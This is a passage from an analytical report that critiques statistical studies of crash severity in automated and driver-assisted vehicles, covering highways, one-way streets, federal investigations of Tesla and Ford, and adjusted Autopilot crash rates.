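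The Teslas also differed from the other vehicles in the data because their drivers were supervising a Level 2 system, whereas the California reports concerned companies' test vehicles. The two Tesla crashes are evidence about driver assistance on highways, but they provide little evidence about vehicles that drive themselves.

Wang and Li fitted both a regression and a decision tree, and the highway result comes only from the tree. The regression had a single predictor, whether the automated vehicle was at fault. Among crashes in automated mode, the odds of a less severe outcome were 57 times as high when the automated vehicle was not at fault, with an interval of about 8 to 400. Among crashes under manual control, the coefficient was −18.6 with a standard error of zero. This usually means that one group had no variation in outcome, here probably because no one was injured in the manual crashes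 where the automated vehicle was at fault.

The tree classified 91% of the crashes correctly, but Wang and Li tested it on the same crashes they had used to build it. Predicting "no injury" for every crash would have been correct for 86%. The tree identified all four of the worst crashes, including the only incapacitating one, and 2 of the other 12 injury crashes. It probably overfit to the incapacitating crash, since there was only one.

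The roadway categories also mixed places, such as "highway" and "signalized intersection", with maneuvers, such as "lane-changing" and "overtaking". A car that sideswiped another while changing lanes on a freeway would have fit two categories.

### California models with almost no highway crashes

Later studies had more reports but could not test the highway finding. Torres, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Investigating Traffic Crashes Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, analyzed 209 California reports from January 2018 to October 2020. They state in their abstract that they found no significant risk factors for severity, but the only regression they report predicts collision type, and road type is not one of its seven predictors. Their null result is therefore not evidence against a highway effect. When they discuss road type, they cite Wang and Li's conclusion.

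*Divergent Effects of Factors on Crash Severity* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compares automated with manual driving in 180 San Francisco crashes. It counts a crash as automated even if the test driver took over just before impact. Injuries occurred in 22 of the 96 automated crashes and 14 of the 84 manual ones. Speed limits ranged from 15 to 30 mph, and only one crash happened in the highest road class, so the data include almost no highway driving.

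The researchers used a hierarchical logistic regression, which lets the baseline risk differ between companies and vehicle model years. They started with 40 candidate features and kept the eight that fitted best for automated crashes. The table below shows four of them. The published standard errors do not match the published intervals, so the last column gives the interval that each standard error implies.

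| Feature of automated crashes | Odds ratio for injury | Published 95% interval | Interval from the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle moving, not stopped | 1.57 | 1.13–2.18 | 0.91–2.72 |
| Public transit line on the street | 1.48 | 1.06–2.05 | 1.24–1.76 |
| Daytime | 0.79 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.68–0.93 |
| Rain | 1.09 | 1.03–1.16 | 0.64–1.86 |

The published interval for rain cannot be right, because only three of the automated crashes happened in rain, too few to estimate an odds ratio so precisely. If the standard errors are correct, five of the eight intervals should contain 1, including those for rain and for a moving vehicle.

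Twenty-two injuries are too few for 40 candidate features. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome per feature, and searching 40 features will turn up a few apparent effects by chance. *A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2021) has the same weakness, with 15 features and 35 injury crashes among 259 California reports. Its researchers ranked the features with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which measures how closely a variable follows a bell curve, not how closely it relates to injury. They also noted that the relative speed of the two vehicles, which matters greatly for injury, was missing from 176 of the 259 reports.

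California had 606 crash reports by September 2023, and 15.4% of those crashes injured someone. A decision tree trained on 70% of them linked injuries to intersections with traffic lights. About 35% of all the crashes happened at such intersections, so many injuries would happen there even if the lights made no difference. The tree also did not consistently predict more injuries at these intersections. When both vehicles were going straight and the software stayed engaged, it put the chance of injury at 70% at an intersection with lights and 95% elsewhere. The tree was right for 71% of the crashes held back for testing, but always predicting "no injury" would have been right for about 85%.

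Crash reports from one city are also not independent. *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment* (2025) maps 496 San Francisco crashes from 2019 to 2024, which cluster around downtown, and criticizes earlier studies for ignoring location. Crashes on the same few blocks share traffic, street layout and hours of operation, so a model that treats them as independent will produce uncertainty intervals that are too narrow.

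### A model of 1,477 federal reports

In *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a much larger file. They took the federal reports on ADS vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025, merged multiple reports of the same crash, dropped incomplete records and kept 1,477 crashes. Leaving out Level 2 avoids the mixture of automation levels in Wang and Li's data. The raw counts by roadway type are:

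| Roadway type | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Street | 849 | 57% |
| Intersection | 464 | 31% |
| Parking lot | 98 | 7% |
| Highway or freeway | 59 | 4% |
| Other | 7 | 0.5% |

The small number of highway crashes mostly reflects where the fleets drove. Waymo did not open freeway trips to the public until November 2025, after the period these reports cover, so many of the 59 vehicles were probably cars with test drivers, or trucks. The model's 14 features do not include the operator or the type of automated vehicle, so any highway effect in it could come from a heavier vehicle or a different company.

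Of the 1,477 crashes, 109 caused a minor injury and 32 a moderate injury or worse. A model trained on such data can score well by predicting no injury for every crash. To address this, Li and colleagues oversampled, adding artificial crashes of the rare kinds to the training data. Their formula increases the number of crashes with moderate or worse injuries from about 22 to about 143, so roughly 85% of these crashes in the training data were artificial.

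To keep out implausible artificial crashes, the researchers trained several other models on real crashes only. They used those models to check whether each artificial crash fit its assigned severity and was clearly distinct from the other two. They also checked that it was similar to real crashes. They then tested the final model on real crashes not used to train it, repeating the process with five random splits of the data.

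| Test result | Without screening | With the best screening | Always answering "no injury" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes classified correctly | 87% | 87% | 90% |
| Average share correct across the three severities | 35.8% | 37.7% | 33.3% |
| Minor-injury crashes identified | 12% | 18% | 0% |
| Crashes with moderate or worse injury identified | not reported | 0% | 0% |

Screening raised the number of minor-injury crashes the model identified from about 4 to 6 of the 33 in each test set. But the model identified no crashes with a moderate or worse injury, so any conclusions drawn from it about those crashes are speculative. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there were too few such crashes for stable patterns.

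The study used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to examine the model's behavior. For each crash, SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction and divides it among the features. It calculates each feature's contribution by comparing predictions with and without that feature, in many combinations with the others. A feature's importance score is the average size of its contribution across crashes.

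For crashes with no injury or a minor one, the most important features were the other party's movement, the automated vehicle's movement and the type of other party. The model associated stopped vehicles with no injury, and turning vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists with minor injury. For moderate or worse injuries, the posted speed limit was the most important feature.

Li and colleagues also write that roadway type became more informative for these severe crashes, but it is not among the model's six most important features for them. The month of the crash ranks third, with June highest. June had 87 crashes, of which about two would have caused a moderate or worse injury at the average rate, so one or two extra cases could have produced the pattern. If chance can put the month third, a feature's rank is weak evidence that it matters.

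To measure the effect of the speed limit, the researchers set every test crash to the same limit, recorded the average predicted probability of a moderate or worse injury, and repeated this for each limit:

| Posted speed limit | Recorded crashes | Average predicted chance of moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph or less | 224 | about 1.0% |
| 25–35 mph | 1,066 | about 1.0% |
| 40–45 mph | 129 | 2.4% |
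| 50 mph or more | 58 | 2.7% |

The increase is physically plausible, since another driver is likely to be going faster where the limit is higher. But the calculation also assigns a 50 mph limit to crashes in parking lots, a combination with no real examples in the data. The probabilities are also unreliable. The model's average predicted probability of minor injury is 13.5%, nearly twice the 7.4% rate in the records, probably because oversampling made such crashes look more common than they are.

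### Pooling Level 2 with Level 4

Ding, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023), in *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation*, fitted separate severity models to 1,001 Level 2 crashes and 548 Level 4 crashes. They found that 67% of the Level 2 crashes happened on highways, while 94% of the Level 4 crashes happened in more urban settings. The factors they single out for injury are weather, driver type, the vehicle's model year and mileage, and whether the contact was at the front or rear, but not road type.

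A single model for both groups could produce a highway effect from nothing. In this invented example, which has roughly the same mix of roads, 30% of Level 2 crashes and 10% of Level 4 crashes injure someone, whatever the road:

| | Highway crashes | Injured someone | Other crashes | Injured someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 670 | 201 (30%) | 330 | 99 (30%) |
| Level 4 | 30 | 3 (10%) | 520 | 52 (10%) |
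| Both together | 700 | 204 (29%) | 850 | 151 (18%) |

The pooled odds ratio for highways is 1.9. With so many crashes, its confidence interval would exclude 1, and a researcher would report a significant effect that neither automation level shows on its own. A gap in severity between the two levels is realistic because their reporting thresholds differ. Adding automation level to the model would remove the effect in this example, but some effect would remain if Level 2's higher reporting threshold excluded more street crashes than highway crashes. That is likely, because minor crashes are more common on slow roads.

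### Separating the speed limit from the road

In Li and colleagues' data, 59 crashes happened on highways or freeways and 58 happened where the speed limit was 50 mph or more. They do not report how many crashes were in both groups, but the overlap is probably large. A model can separate the effects of road type and speed limit only through the crashes in just one group. If 50 crashes were in both, the correlation between the two features would be about 0.85, and the variance of each estimated effect would be about 3.6 times as large as if the features were uncorrelated.

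Researchers call this multiplier the variance inflation factor, and many accept any value below 10, as Ren and colleagues did. A factor of 3.6 is well under that limit but still nearly doubles the standard error. Overlap also distorts importance scores, because a model can get the same information from either feature. Roadway type may have ranked low in the federal model only because the speed limit already provided most of the same information.

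Even without the overlap, the federal file is too small to reliably detect a moderate highway effect. If highways doubled the odds of injury, a simple comparison would detect the effect about half the time, given 59 highway crashes and 141 injury crashes in all. For moderate or worse injuries, with only 32 cases, it would detect a doubling about one time in six. Not finding a highway effect in this file is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

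The best-supported finding is that crashes are more likely to injure someone when the automated vehicle is moving than when it has stopped. It appears in the San Francisco reports of 2018 to 2021, though with a doubtful interval, and in the federal reports from 2021 onward. Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern when they judged which crashes warranted a call to the police, but they used many of the same federal reports, so their result is only partly independent evidence. The higher risk to pedestrians and cyclists is also credible, since they have no vehicle around them to absorb the impact. In the federal model, the predicted chance that a crash caused no injury was 59% when they were involved, compared with more than 91% when the automated vehicle hit a truck or a fixed object.

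The link between higher speed limits and severe injury is plausible, but its size is unknown. None of these models shows that a highway makes an injury worse after accounting for impact speed, because none had that speed for most of its crashes. More reports of the same kind will not fill the gap. In *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 970 California reports dated up to March 2026 and found that the reports describe the general type of crash much better than the details of how the vehicles interacted. Closing speed and delta-v would have to come from the vehicles' own logs.

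## One-way streets

Torres and colleagues list one-way roads, along with highways, as a road type linked to the severity of automated-vehicle crashes. The one-way claim goes back to a 2019 study of 72 California crashes, probably including about three injury crashes on one-way streets. That study apparently found a protective effect, which a later study with good street data did not confirm.

### What a one-way layout changes

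Traffic engineers count conflict points, the places at an intersection where two vehicles' paths cross, merge or separate. An intersection of two-way streets with one lane in each direction has 32, including 16 where paths cross and a mistake can cause a T-bone crash. An intersection of two single-lane one-way streets has five, and paths cross at only one of them. A driver turning left from one of these one-way streets into the other has no oncoming traffic to judge, and a head-on crash can happen only if someone is driving the wrong way.

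One-way streets usually have two or more lanes, and drivers change lanes to pass a double-parked van or reach a turn, which causes sideswipes. Extra lanes also endanger pedestrians. A car that stops in the near lane to let someone cross can hide that person from a driver coming up in the next lane.

Speeds can rise too, because traffic lights are easier to time on one-way streets. If signals are 400 feet apart and each turns green 11 seconds after the one before, a car doing 25 mph gets a green light at every signal. On a two-way street, timing that suits one direction usually disrupts the other. The effect on safety depends on the speed the city picks. With the lights set for 25 mph, a driver doing 35 reaches each signal about 3 seconds before it turns green, so speeding saves no time. Setting the lights for 35 mph encourages people to drive at 35.

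### Evidence from human drivers

Cities converted many downtown streets to one-way in the mid-20th century to move more traffic, and engineers often reported fewer crashes afterward. Some cities have since changed streets back. Louisville, Kentucky, returned two one-way streets near downtown to two-way traffic in 2011. The planning researchers William Riggs and John Gilderbloom found that collisions then fell by 36% on one street and 60% on the other, although traffic increased on both.

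Those are large drops, but they come from only two streets. Crash counts on a single street vary a lot from year to year, and cities tend to convert streets with bad recent crash records, which would partly improve anyway. Conversion also usually brings new markings and signals, so the change in traffic direction may not account for all of the improvement.

A study in Hamilton, Ontario, compared one-way and two-way streets rather than following the same streets over time. Between 1978 and 1994, the rate at which drivers injured child pedestrians was 2.5 times as high on one-way streets as on two-way streets. One-way streets are more common in dense city centers, where more children walk, so the neighborhood probably accounts for some of the difference.

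Evidence from human drivers therefore gives no firm prediction for automated vehicles. One-way streets remove some of the most dangerous conflicts between vehicles, but their extra lanes and higher speeds may increase the danger to pedestrians. The net effect could well differ between a quiet one-lane street and a four-lane downtown artery, although both are recorded as "one-way" in the data.

### The 2019 study

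Xu, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical analysis of the patterns and characteristics of connected and autonomous vehicle involved crashes*, used California's collision reports to fit logistic regressions for severity and collision type. Pokorny and Høye (2022), in a review table in *Descriptive analysis of reports on autonomous vehicle collisions in California*, list the sample as 72 collisions from January 2015 to June 2018. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues name five main factors for severity: driving mode, collision location, roadside parking, rear-end collision and one-way road. They do not say there whether a one-way road made crashes more or less severe, or by how much.

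Later papers repeat the finding in different forms. Torres and colleagues call one-way roads a main factor "contributing to the crash severity level", which most readers would take to mean worse crashes, but Ren and colleagues write that a one-way road would decrease severity. Neither paper gives an odds ratio or an interval.

Ren and colleagues' version is more specific, but a summary can reverse the direction of a result. This happened in an earlier version of their paper, *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2021). According to its abstract, turning makes rear-end crashes less likely, but in the fitted model turning raises the odds of a rear-end crash by 67% in automated mode.

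### How many one-way injury crashes there can have been

The sample's size limits the precision of the one-way result. Pokorny and Høye's table includes a study by Boggs, Wali and Khattak of 124 California collisions from October 2014 to November 2018, 13% of which injured someone. At that rate, about 9 of the 72 collisions in the 2019 sample would have caused injuries. Ren and colleagues looked up the layout of every street in their San Francisco data and found that 62 of 180 crashes (34%) happened on one-way streets. If that share also held for the 72 collisions, about 25 were on one-way streets, including about 3 of the 9 injury crashes if layout made no difference to injury risk. The true figure is probably lower, because the 2019 sample covered all of California, including suburbs such as Mountain View with few one-way streets.

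The table shows what a simple comparison would give for different splits of the 9 injury crashes between one-way streets (25 crashes in total) and elsewhere (47). It assumes that severity meant injury or no injury.

| Injury crashes on one-way streets | Injury crashes elsewhere | Odds ratio for one-way | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.02–1.7 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.10–2.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.21–4.1 |
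| 4 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.39–6.6 |

Every interval contains 1. Moving a single crash from one column to the other changes the estimate from halving the odds to no effect. A protective effect would be clear only if none of the 9 injury crashes had happened on a one-way street, which would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. One or none of the 9 would occur there by chance about 11% of the time.

Xu and colleagues used a bootstrap, a common way to handle small samples. The software draws 72 crashes at random from the original 72, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the regression to the new set. After many repetitions, the spread of the results indicates the uncertainty.

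The method avoids some assumptions that fail in small samples, but it cannot add crashes to the data. If the file held three one-way injury crashes, about 5% of the draws would contain none of them, and if it held two, about 13% would. In those draws, the estimated odds ratio for one-way streets falls toward zero. The regression also has five predictors and only about nine injuries, which is fewer than two injuries per predictor, while the usual rule of thumb is about ten.

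A small study that finds a significant effect is also likely to exaggerate it. If one-way streets halved the odds of injury, a simple comparison of 72 crashes would find a significant effect only about one time in nine, and only when chance made the reduction look like roughly 80% or more. So even if one-way streets do reduce the odds of injury, the published estimate would probably be too large.

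### Crash type as a step on the way to injury

The 2019 list includes both rear-end collisions and one-way roads, which makes the one-way result harder to interpret. According to the earlier version of Ren and colleagues' paper, Boggs, Wali and Khattak found that an automated vehicle's crash was more likely to be a rear-end collision on a one-way street. Torres and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues found rear-end collisions more severe than any other type. If both findings are correct, one-way streets affect severity partly by making rear-end collisions more likely, and a regression that holds crash type constant leaves out that part of the effect.

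An invented example shows how much this could matter. On two-way streets, half of the crashes are rear-end collisions. Of those, 20% injure someone, compared with 8% of other crashes, so 14% of all crashes cause injury. On one-way streets, each type is a quarter less likely to injure anyone (15% and 6%), but 70% of the crashes are rear-end collisions, so 12.3% of all crashes cause injury. The regression would estimate a reduction of about a quarter, but the overall share of crashes causing injury would be only about 12% lower.

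The reason one-way streets have more rear-end collisions is uncertain. Pokorny and Høye attribute many rear-end collisions to automated vehicles that brake sharply when a signal turns yellow while the driver behind expects them to keep going. Drivers may make this mistake more often on streets with timed signals, where they get used to a series of green lights, but nobody has tested the idea with these reports.

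### San Francisco, parking and low speeds

In a statewide sample, one-way streets are partly a proxy for central San Francisco. Most of the city's one-way streets are in and around downtown, where Cruise tested, while Waymo did much of its early testing in Mountain View. The two places differed in ways unrelated to the direction of traffic. In the data Goodall analyzed, other drivers rear-ended Cruise's cars about four times as often per mile as Waymo's.

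Differences between places can look like an effect of street layout, just as pooling Level 2 and Level 4 crashes can produce a spurious highway effect. Suburbs have few one-way streets, so if suburban crashes injured people more often than city-center crashes, one-way streets would look safer even if the layout had no effect on injury.

The bias could equally run the other way. In Ren and colleagues' San Francisco data, from 2018 to 2021, 20% of crashes injured someone, compared with 13% in the earlier statewide sample. If crashes in central San Francisco were more likely to cause injury, one-way streets would look more dangerous than they are. Xu and colleagues included collision location and roadside parking among their factors, but nine injuries are far too few to adjust for several overlapping features.

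In Ren and colleagues' data, 81 of the 96 automated-mode crashes happened on streets with curbside parking, leaving only 15 on streets without it, one-way and two-way combined. Speed limits varied even less. The limit was 25 mph or lower in 85 of the 96 crashes, so these reports contain little about the multi-lane one-way streets with faster traffic that worry city planners most.

### Later California data

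Ren and colleagues ran a similar test of one-way streets. They took street layouts from TransBASE, a San Francisco database that links transport and health data to street segments and intersections, and tested "one-way" as a candidate feature in their models. It was not in the best-fitting severity models for either automated or manual driving. The 2021 version of their study also modeled whether a crash was a rear-end collision. "One-way" was not in those models either, so the study did not confirm the finding of Boggs, Wali and Khattak. The rear-end model for automated driving did include curbside parking, with an odds ratio of 1.46.

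The omission of one-way streets is weak evidence that they have no effect on injury. If layout made no difference, about 8 of the 22 injury crashes in automated mode would have happened on one-way streets. A simple comparison could rule out chance only if one-way streets cut the odds of injury by more than 60% or multiplied them by about 2.7.

In the same data, 34 of the 96 automated-mode crashes (35%) and 28 of the 84 manual ones (33%) happened on one-way streets. The odds ratio is 1.10, with an interval of 0.59 to 2.0, so the software had no obvious special difficulty with one-way streets compared with the test drivers. This rough comparison assumes that the cars drove a similar share of their miles on one-way streets in both modes, which cannot be confirmed from the reports.

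Other California studies add little. Torres and colleagues did not record street layout. Pokorny and Høye counted 208 collisions from January 2021 to June 2022, of which only 24 injured anyone, 22 of them slightly. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* covers 290 crashes from 2019 to 2022, but it defines severity as vehicle damage, which occurred in 259 of them, so its results would not show whether fewer people are hurt on one-way streets.

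A test with an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the odds of injury on one-way streets would need roughly 970 crashes, assuming that a third of them happened on one-way streets and that 13% of the rest caused injury. California has now collected about that many reports (Alam and colleagues analyzed 970 dated up to March 2026), but the street layout for each crash is missing.

### Recovering the layout from crash locations

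The federal form has no option for a one-way street, but an analyst can often add this detail afterward. California's reports give the location of each crash, and Ren and colleagues used it to match their reports to TransBASE. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* took the road type, number of lanes and medians from Google Street View. The same approach works for federal reports when the operator's narrative names the streets.

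Intersection crashes need the most care to classify. They make up about two thirds of the crashes in Ren and colleagues' data, and a one-way street often crosses a two-way street. The analyst has to establish which street each vehicle was on and which way it was heading, then decide whether to call the crash one-way. The map also has to date from the time of the crash, because cities convert streets between one-way and two-way.

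A crash rate for one-way streets would also need the fleet's mileage on them. Each downtown cell in Waymo's published mileage data includes both one-way and two-way streets, and only the companies' route logs could separate the mileage by type.

### Driverless cars going the wrong way

One-way streets create the hazard of a vehicle traveling against traffic. If two cars of equal weight collide head-on at 25 mph each, the closing speed is 50 mph and each car's delta-v is about 25 mph, twice what it would be if one car were stopped.

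In June 2024, a police officer in Phoenix pulled over a driverless Waymo that had been driving in an oncoming lane. Waymo blamed inconsistent construction signs. In Ren and colleagues' data, one of the 96 automated-mode crashes involved an improper movement by the automated vehicle, a category that includes suddenly entering the opposite lane. California's collision form lists traveling the wrong way among the movements before a crash, so an analyst can search for such cases. But the Phoenix car hit nothing, and wrong-way trips without a collision produce no collision report, so crash files cannot show how often automated vehicles drive the wrong way.

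## Driver assistance on highways

Most reported high-speed crashes in which automation was on, or had just been switched off, involve Level 2 driver assistance. In the IIHS study, only 11 of the 734 Level 4 vehicles with a known speed were going 45 mph or more before the crash. In the mainly Level 2 groups that Palit and colleagues identified, the average was 45 mph. People use driver assistance mostly on fast roads, and they cover far more miles with it than robotaxis do. It is uncertain whether driver assistance makes those roads safer, because the mileage figures come from the manufacturers. When one independent analysis adjusted for road type, Tesla's reported safety advantage fell from 43% to 10%.

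### Miles, speed and supervision

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) takes its mix of road types from an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Their drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with a limit of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of the miles they drove themselves. In another study, 99% of the miles that Cadillac drivers covered using Super Cruise, General Motors' Level 2 system, were on freeways.

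Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also Level 2, but it makes turns and obeys traffic lights on city streets. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its request for European approval, lists nearly 2 billion FSD miles in 2025, more than 700 million of them off highways. The remaining 1.2 billion or so highway miles are more than five times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had driven on all roads by July 2026. Even if the two systems were equally safe per mile, cars using driver assistance would have most of the high-speed crashes.

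Higher speed also leaves the supervising driver less time to correct the software's mistakes. Suppose the software misses a stopped truck 500 feet ahead on a dry road. At 70 mph, the car covers 103 feet per second and needs about 234 feet to stop under hard braking, so the driver must notice the truck and brake within 2.6 seconds. At 25 mph, the driver would have almost 13 seconds.

### Crash patterns at Level 2 and Level 4

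Palit and colleagues kept 2,380 of 2,703 federal records after cleaning. They searched each of their four groups for association rules, which link features that tend to occur together. A rule's confidence is how often the second feature appears when the first does. Its lift is the confidence divided by the share of the whole group that has the second feature, so dividing confidence by lift gives that share.

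In one mainly Level 2 group, 81% of the crashes with front damage on a wet road involved a fixed object. That is 2.15 times the share among all crashes in the group (the lift), which works out to about 38%. The same calculation shows that about 45% of the group's crashes happened on wet roads. In the Level 4 group, the strongest association rules mostly describe another vehicle's front hitting the automated vehicle's rear.

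Mild crashes appear to be the exception in another Level 2 group, although Palit and colleagues describe it as highway rear-end collisions with little or no injury, often without an airbag deployment. Among the group's highway crashes with no reported injury, 77% had no airbag deployment. That is 5.55 times the rate for the whole group (the lift), so only about 14% of the group was recorded as having no deployment.

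Level 2's higher reporting threshold would produce this pattern, because it raises the share of reported crashes that are severe regardless of road or software. The grouping method also adds uncertainty, because the researchers gave each category, such as a road type, an arbitrary number and then measured distances between those numbers.

In an earlier study, *A Comparison of Patterns and Contributing Factors of ADAS and ADS*, Yan, Huang and He reconstructed the sequence of events from the companies' narratives. They started with 1,374 Level 2 and 475 ADS reports filed by November 2022 but could use only 92 and 110, mostly because of duplicates and redactions. Companies had withheld the narrative in 555 of the 697 Level 2 reports left after the first removal of duplicates, and in 80 of 357 ADS reports.

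Counting the events that the researchers list for each type of sequence gives this breakdown:

| What happened | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle had stopped and another vehicle hit it | 9 (10%) | 57 (52%) |
| Automated vehicle was going straight and another vehicle moved into conflict with it | 34 (37%) | 19 (17%) |
| Automated vehicle hit an object | 20 (22%) | 10 (9%) |
| Automated vehicle was turning, merging or slowing | 17 (18%) | 17 (15%) |
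| Another road user broke a traffic rule | 12 (13%) | 7 (6%) |

Distraction or a mistake by the supervising driver appears in the narratives of 10 of the 92 Level 2 crashes, 7 of which ended with the car hitting an object. Owners' accounts probably understate how often this happens, since few people volunteer that they were looking at a phone.

The 92 crashes probably include few Teslas. In a June letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) described Tesla as the only company that routinely redacts crash details. By contrast, 85 to 90% of the cars in two of Palit and colleagues' Level 2 groups were Teslas. Collisions with fixed objects are prominent in both studies, so the pattern is probably not limited to one manufacturer.

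Yan and colleagues cannot show whether highways or higher speeds make injuries worse. They grouped highways, streets and rural roads into one "simple" category, and they left speed, speed limit and automation level out of their injury model because those features had already predicted the type of crash. Wet roads had the largest effect, multiplying the odds of injury by 12.6 (95% interval 4.3 to 36.5). Part of that effect may come from Level 2 crashes, which happen more often in rain and are included in the data only when they are serious. Only 4 of the 92 Level 2 reports were complete, and the researchers used software to fill the gaps in the rest.

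Police records could avoid the dependence on manufacturers. Somvanshi, Tusti and colleagues (2025), in *Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes*, used 4,649 Texas crashes from 2024 with a recorded automation level to train software to infer the level from the other features. Their best model scored 97% for Level 2 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. But they had balanced the data before testing, partly by adding artificial records, so accuracy on real crashes is probably lower. They did not test whether deaths are more common at one level than another.

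### The fatal crashes of 2016 and 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, examined both Tesla deaths behind Wang and Li's highway finding. In May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot was traveling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone near Williston, Florida, when a tractor-trailer turned left across its path. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed the driver.

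NHTSA estimated that an attentive driver could have seen the truck for at least 7 seconds before the crash. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods.

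The road, US 27A, has a median, but side roads cross it, so it is not a freeway. The crash is therefore evidence about the danger of fast roads with cross traffic rather than freeways. In March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot hit another crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida. The car was traveling at 69 mph where the limit was 55, and its driver also died.

In the March 2018 Mountain View crash, a Model X was following another car on the US 101 freeway at about 62 mph when Autopilot steered it left, into the paved wedge between the through lanes and an exit lane. With no car ahead, the cruise control accelerated toward the 75 mph the driver had set. The Model X hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph in a 65 mph zone, and the driver died.

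The driver neither braked nor steered away, and the NTSB concluded that a cell phone game had likely distracted the driver. It also criticized how Tesla monitored driver attention. An earlier crash had crushed the energy-absorbing cushion in front of the barrier, and the state had not yet replaced it. A working cushion would have slowed the car more gradually, so the damaged one made the injuries worse.

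Reconstructions this detailed are rare. No federal rule sets out what a Level 2 car must record about its automation, and according to NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the resulting inconsistency in the data hinders investigators and makes NHTSA's crash file less useful.

### Federal investigations of Tesla and Ford

NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. It began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside, and closed the case in April 2024. Of 956 crashes that its staff reviewed, 467 fell into three patterns:

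| Pattern | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The Tesla left a slippery road, for example in rain | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

The 145 slippery-road cases resemble the wet-road collisions with fixed objects that Palit and colleagues found, though the two sets of crashes probably overlap. NHTSA found that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add stronger attention warnings through a software update. Crashes continued, and when NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked.

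The agency's later concerns about Tesla extend to city streets, where drivers can now use FSD. In October 2025 it began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas for possible failures to obey traffic signals and stop signs, as Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reported. Federal investigations of Tesla were still ongoing in June 2026, according to the senators' letter.

In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at night on interstates in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. NHTSA opened an investigation of BlueCruise that April and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall.

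NHTSA's staff found that the Ford system was designed to ignore stationary objects it detected while the car was traveling at 62 mph or more. Engineers make such choices because braking falsely, for example for a sign beside a curve, could cause a rear-end crash. The driver therefore has to avoid a stopped car in a freeway lane without the system's help, at the speeds where hitting one does the most harm.

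### Autopilot's crash rate after adjusting for road type

Crash reports can't show whether cars crash more or less often with driver assistance on. Tesla has published quarterly crash rates since 2018, counting crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. From mid-2018 to early 2021, Teslas on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile, on average, than Teslas driven manually with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

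Goodall adjusted the comparison because Autopilot miles are mostly freeway miles. Let f be the crash rate on freeways and R the number of times higher the rate is on other roads. With the MIT road shares, the overall rates are

Autopilot rate = f × (0.93 + 0.07R)

rate without Autopilot = f × (0.30 + 0.70R)

Goodall assumed that the crash rate off freeways is 2.01 times the rate on them, based on a federal study that recorded the driving of about 3,500 volunteers. In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without, so Autopilot's rate was 51% lower. Adjusting for road type gives freeway rates of 22.3 and 28.6, a difference of 22%. Across all 11 quarters, the adjustment reduces the average difference from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

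The result depends heavily on R:

| R: crash rate off freeways relative to freeways | Autopilot's adjusted rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% lower |
| 1.7 | 19% lower |
| 2.01 (Goodall's value) | 10% lower |
| 2.3 | No difference |
| 2.8 | 14% higher |

The lowest value comes from the airbag crashes in the same volunteer study. Airbag deployment is the closest match to Tesla's definition, but the study recorded only about nine such crashes, too few to estimate a ratio. The values of 1.7 and 2.8 are the lowest and highest that Scanlon and colleagues found for injury crashes in five metropolitan areas. Autopilot could therefore have been somewhat safer or somewhat more dangerous than manual driving on the same class of road.

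Even a correct R would not account for differences within freeway driving. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to exit, so those miles count as manual even though they are riskier than staying in a lane.

Tesla owners are mostly middle-aged or older, and few are under 25, the age group that crashes most. Adjusting their crash rates to the age mix of all US drivers raised the rates by about 11%. This weakens any comparison with the general public, but the 10% gap between driving with and without Autopilot barely changes, because Goodall applied the same owner ages to both.

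### Tesla's revised figures and current claims

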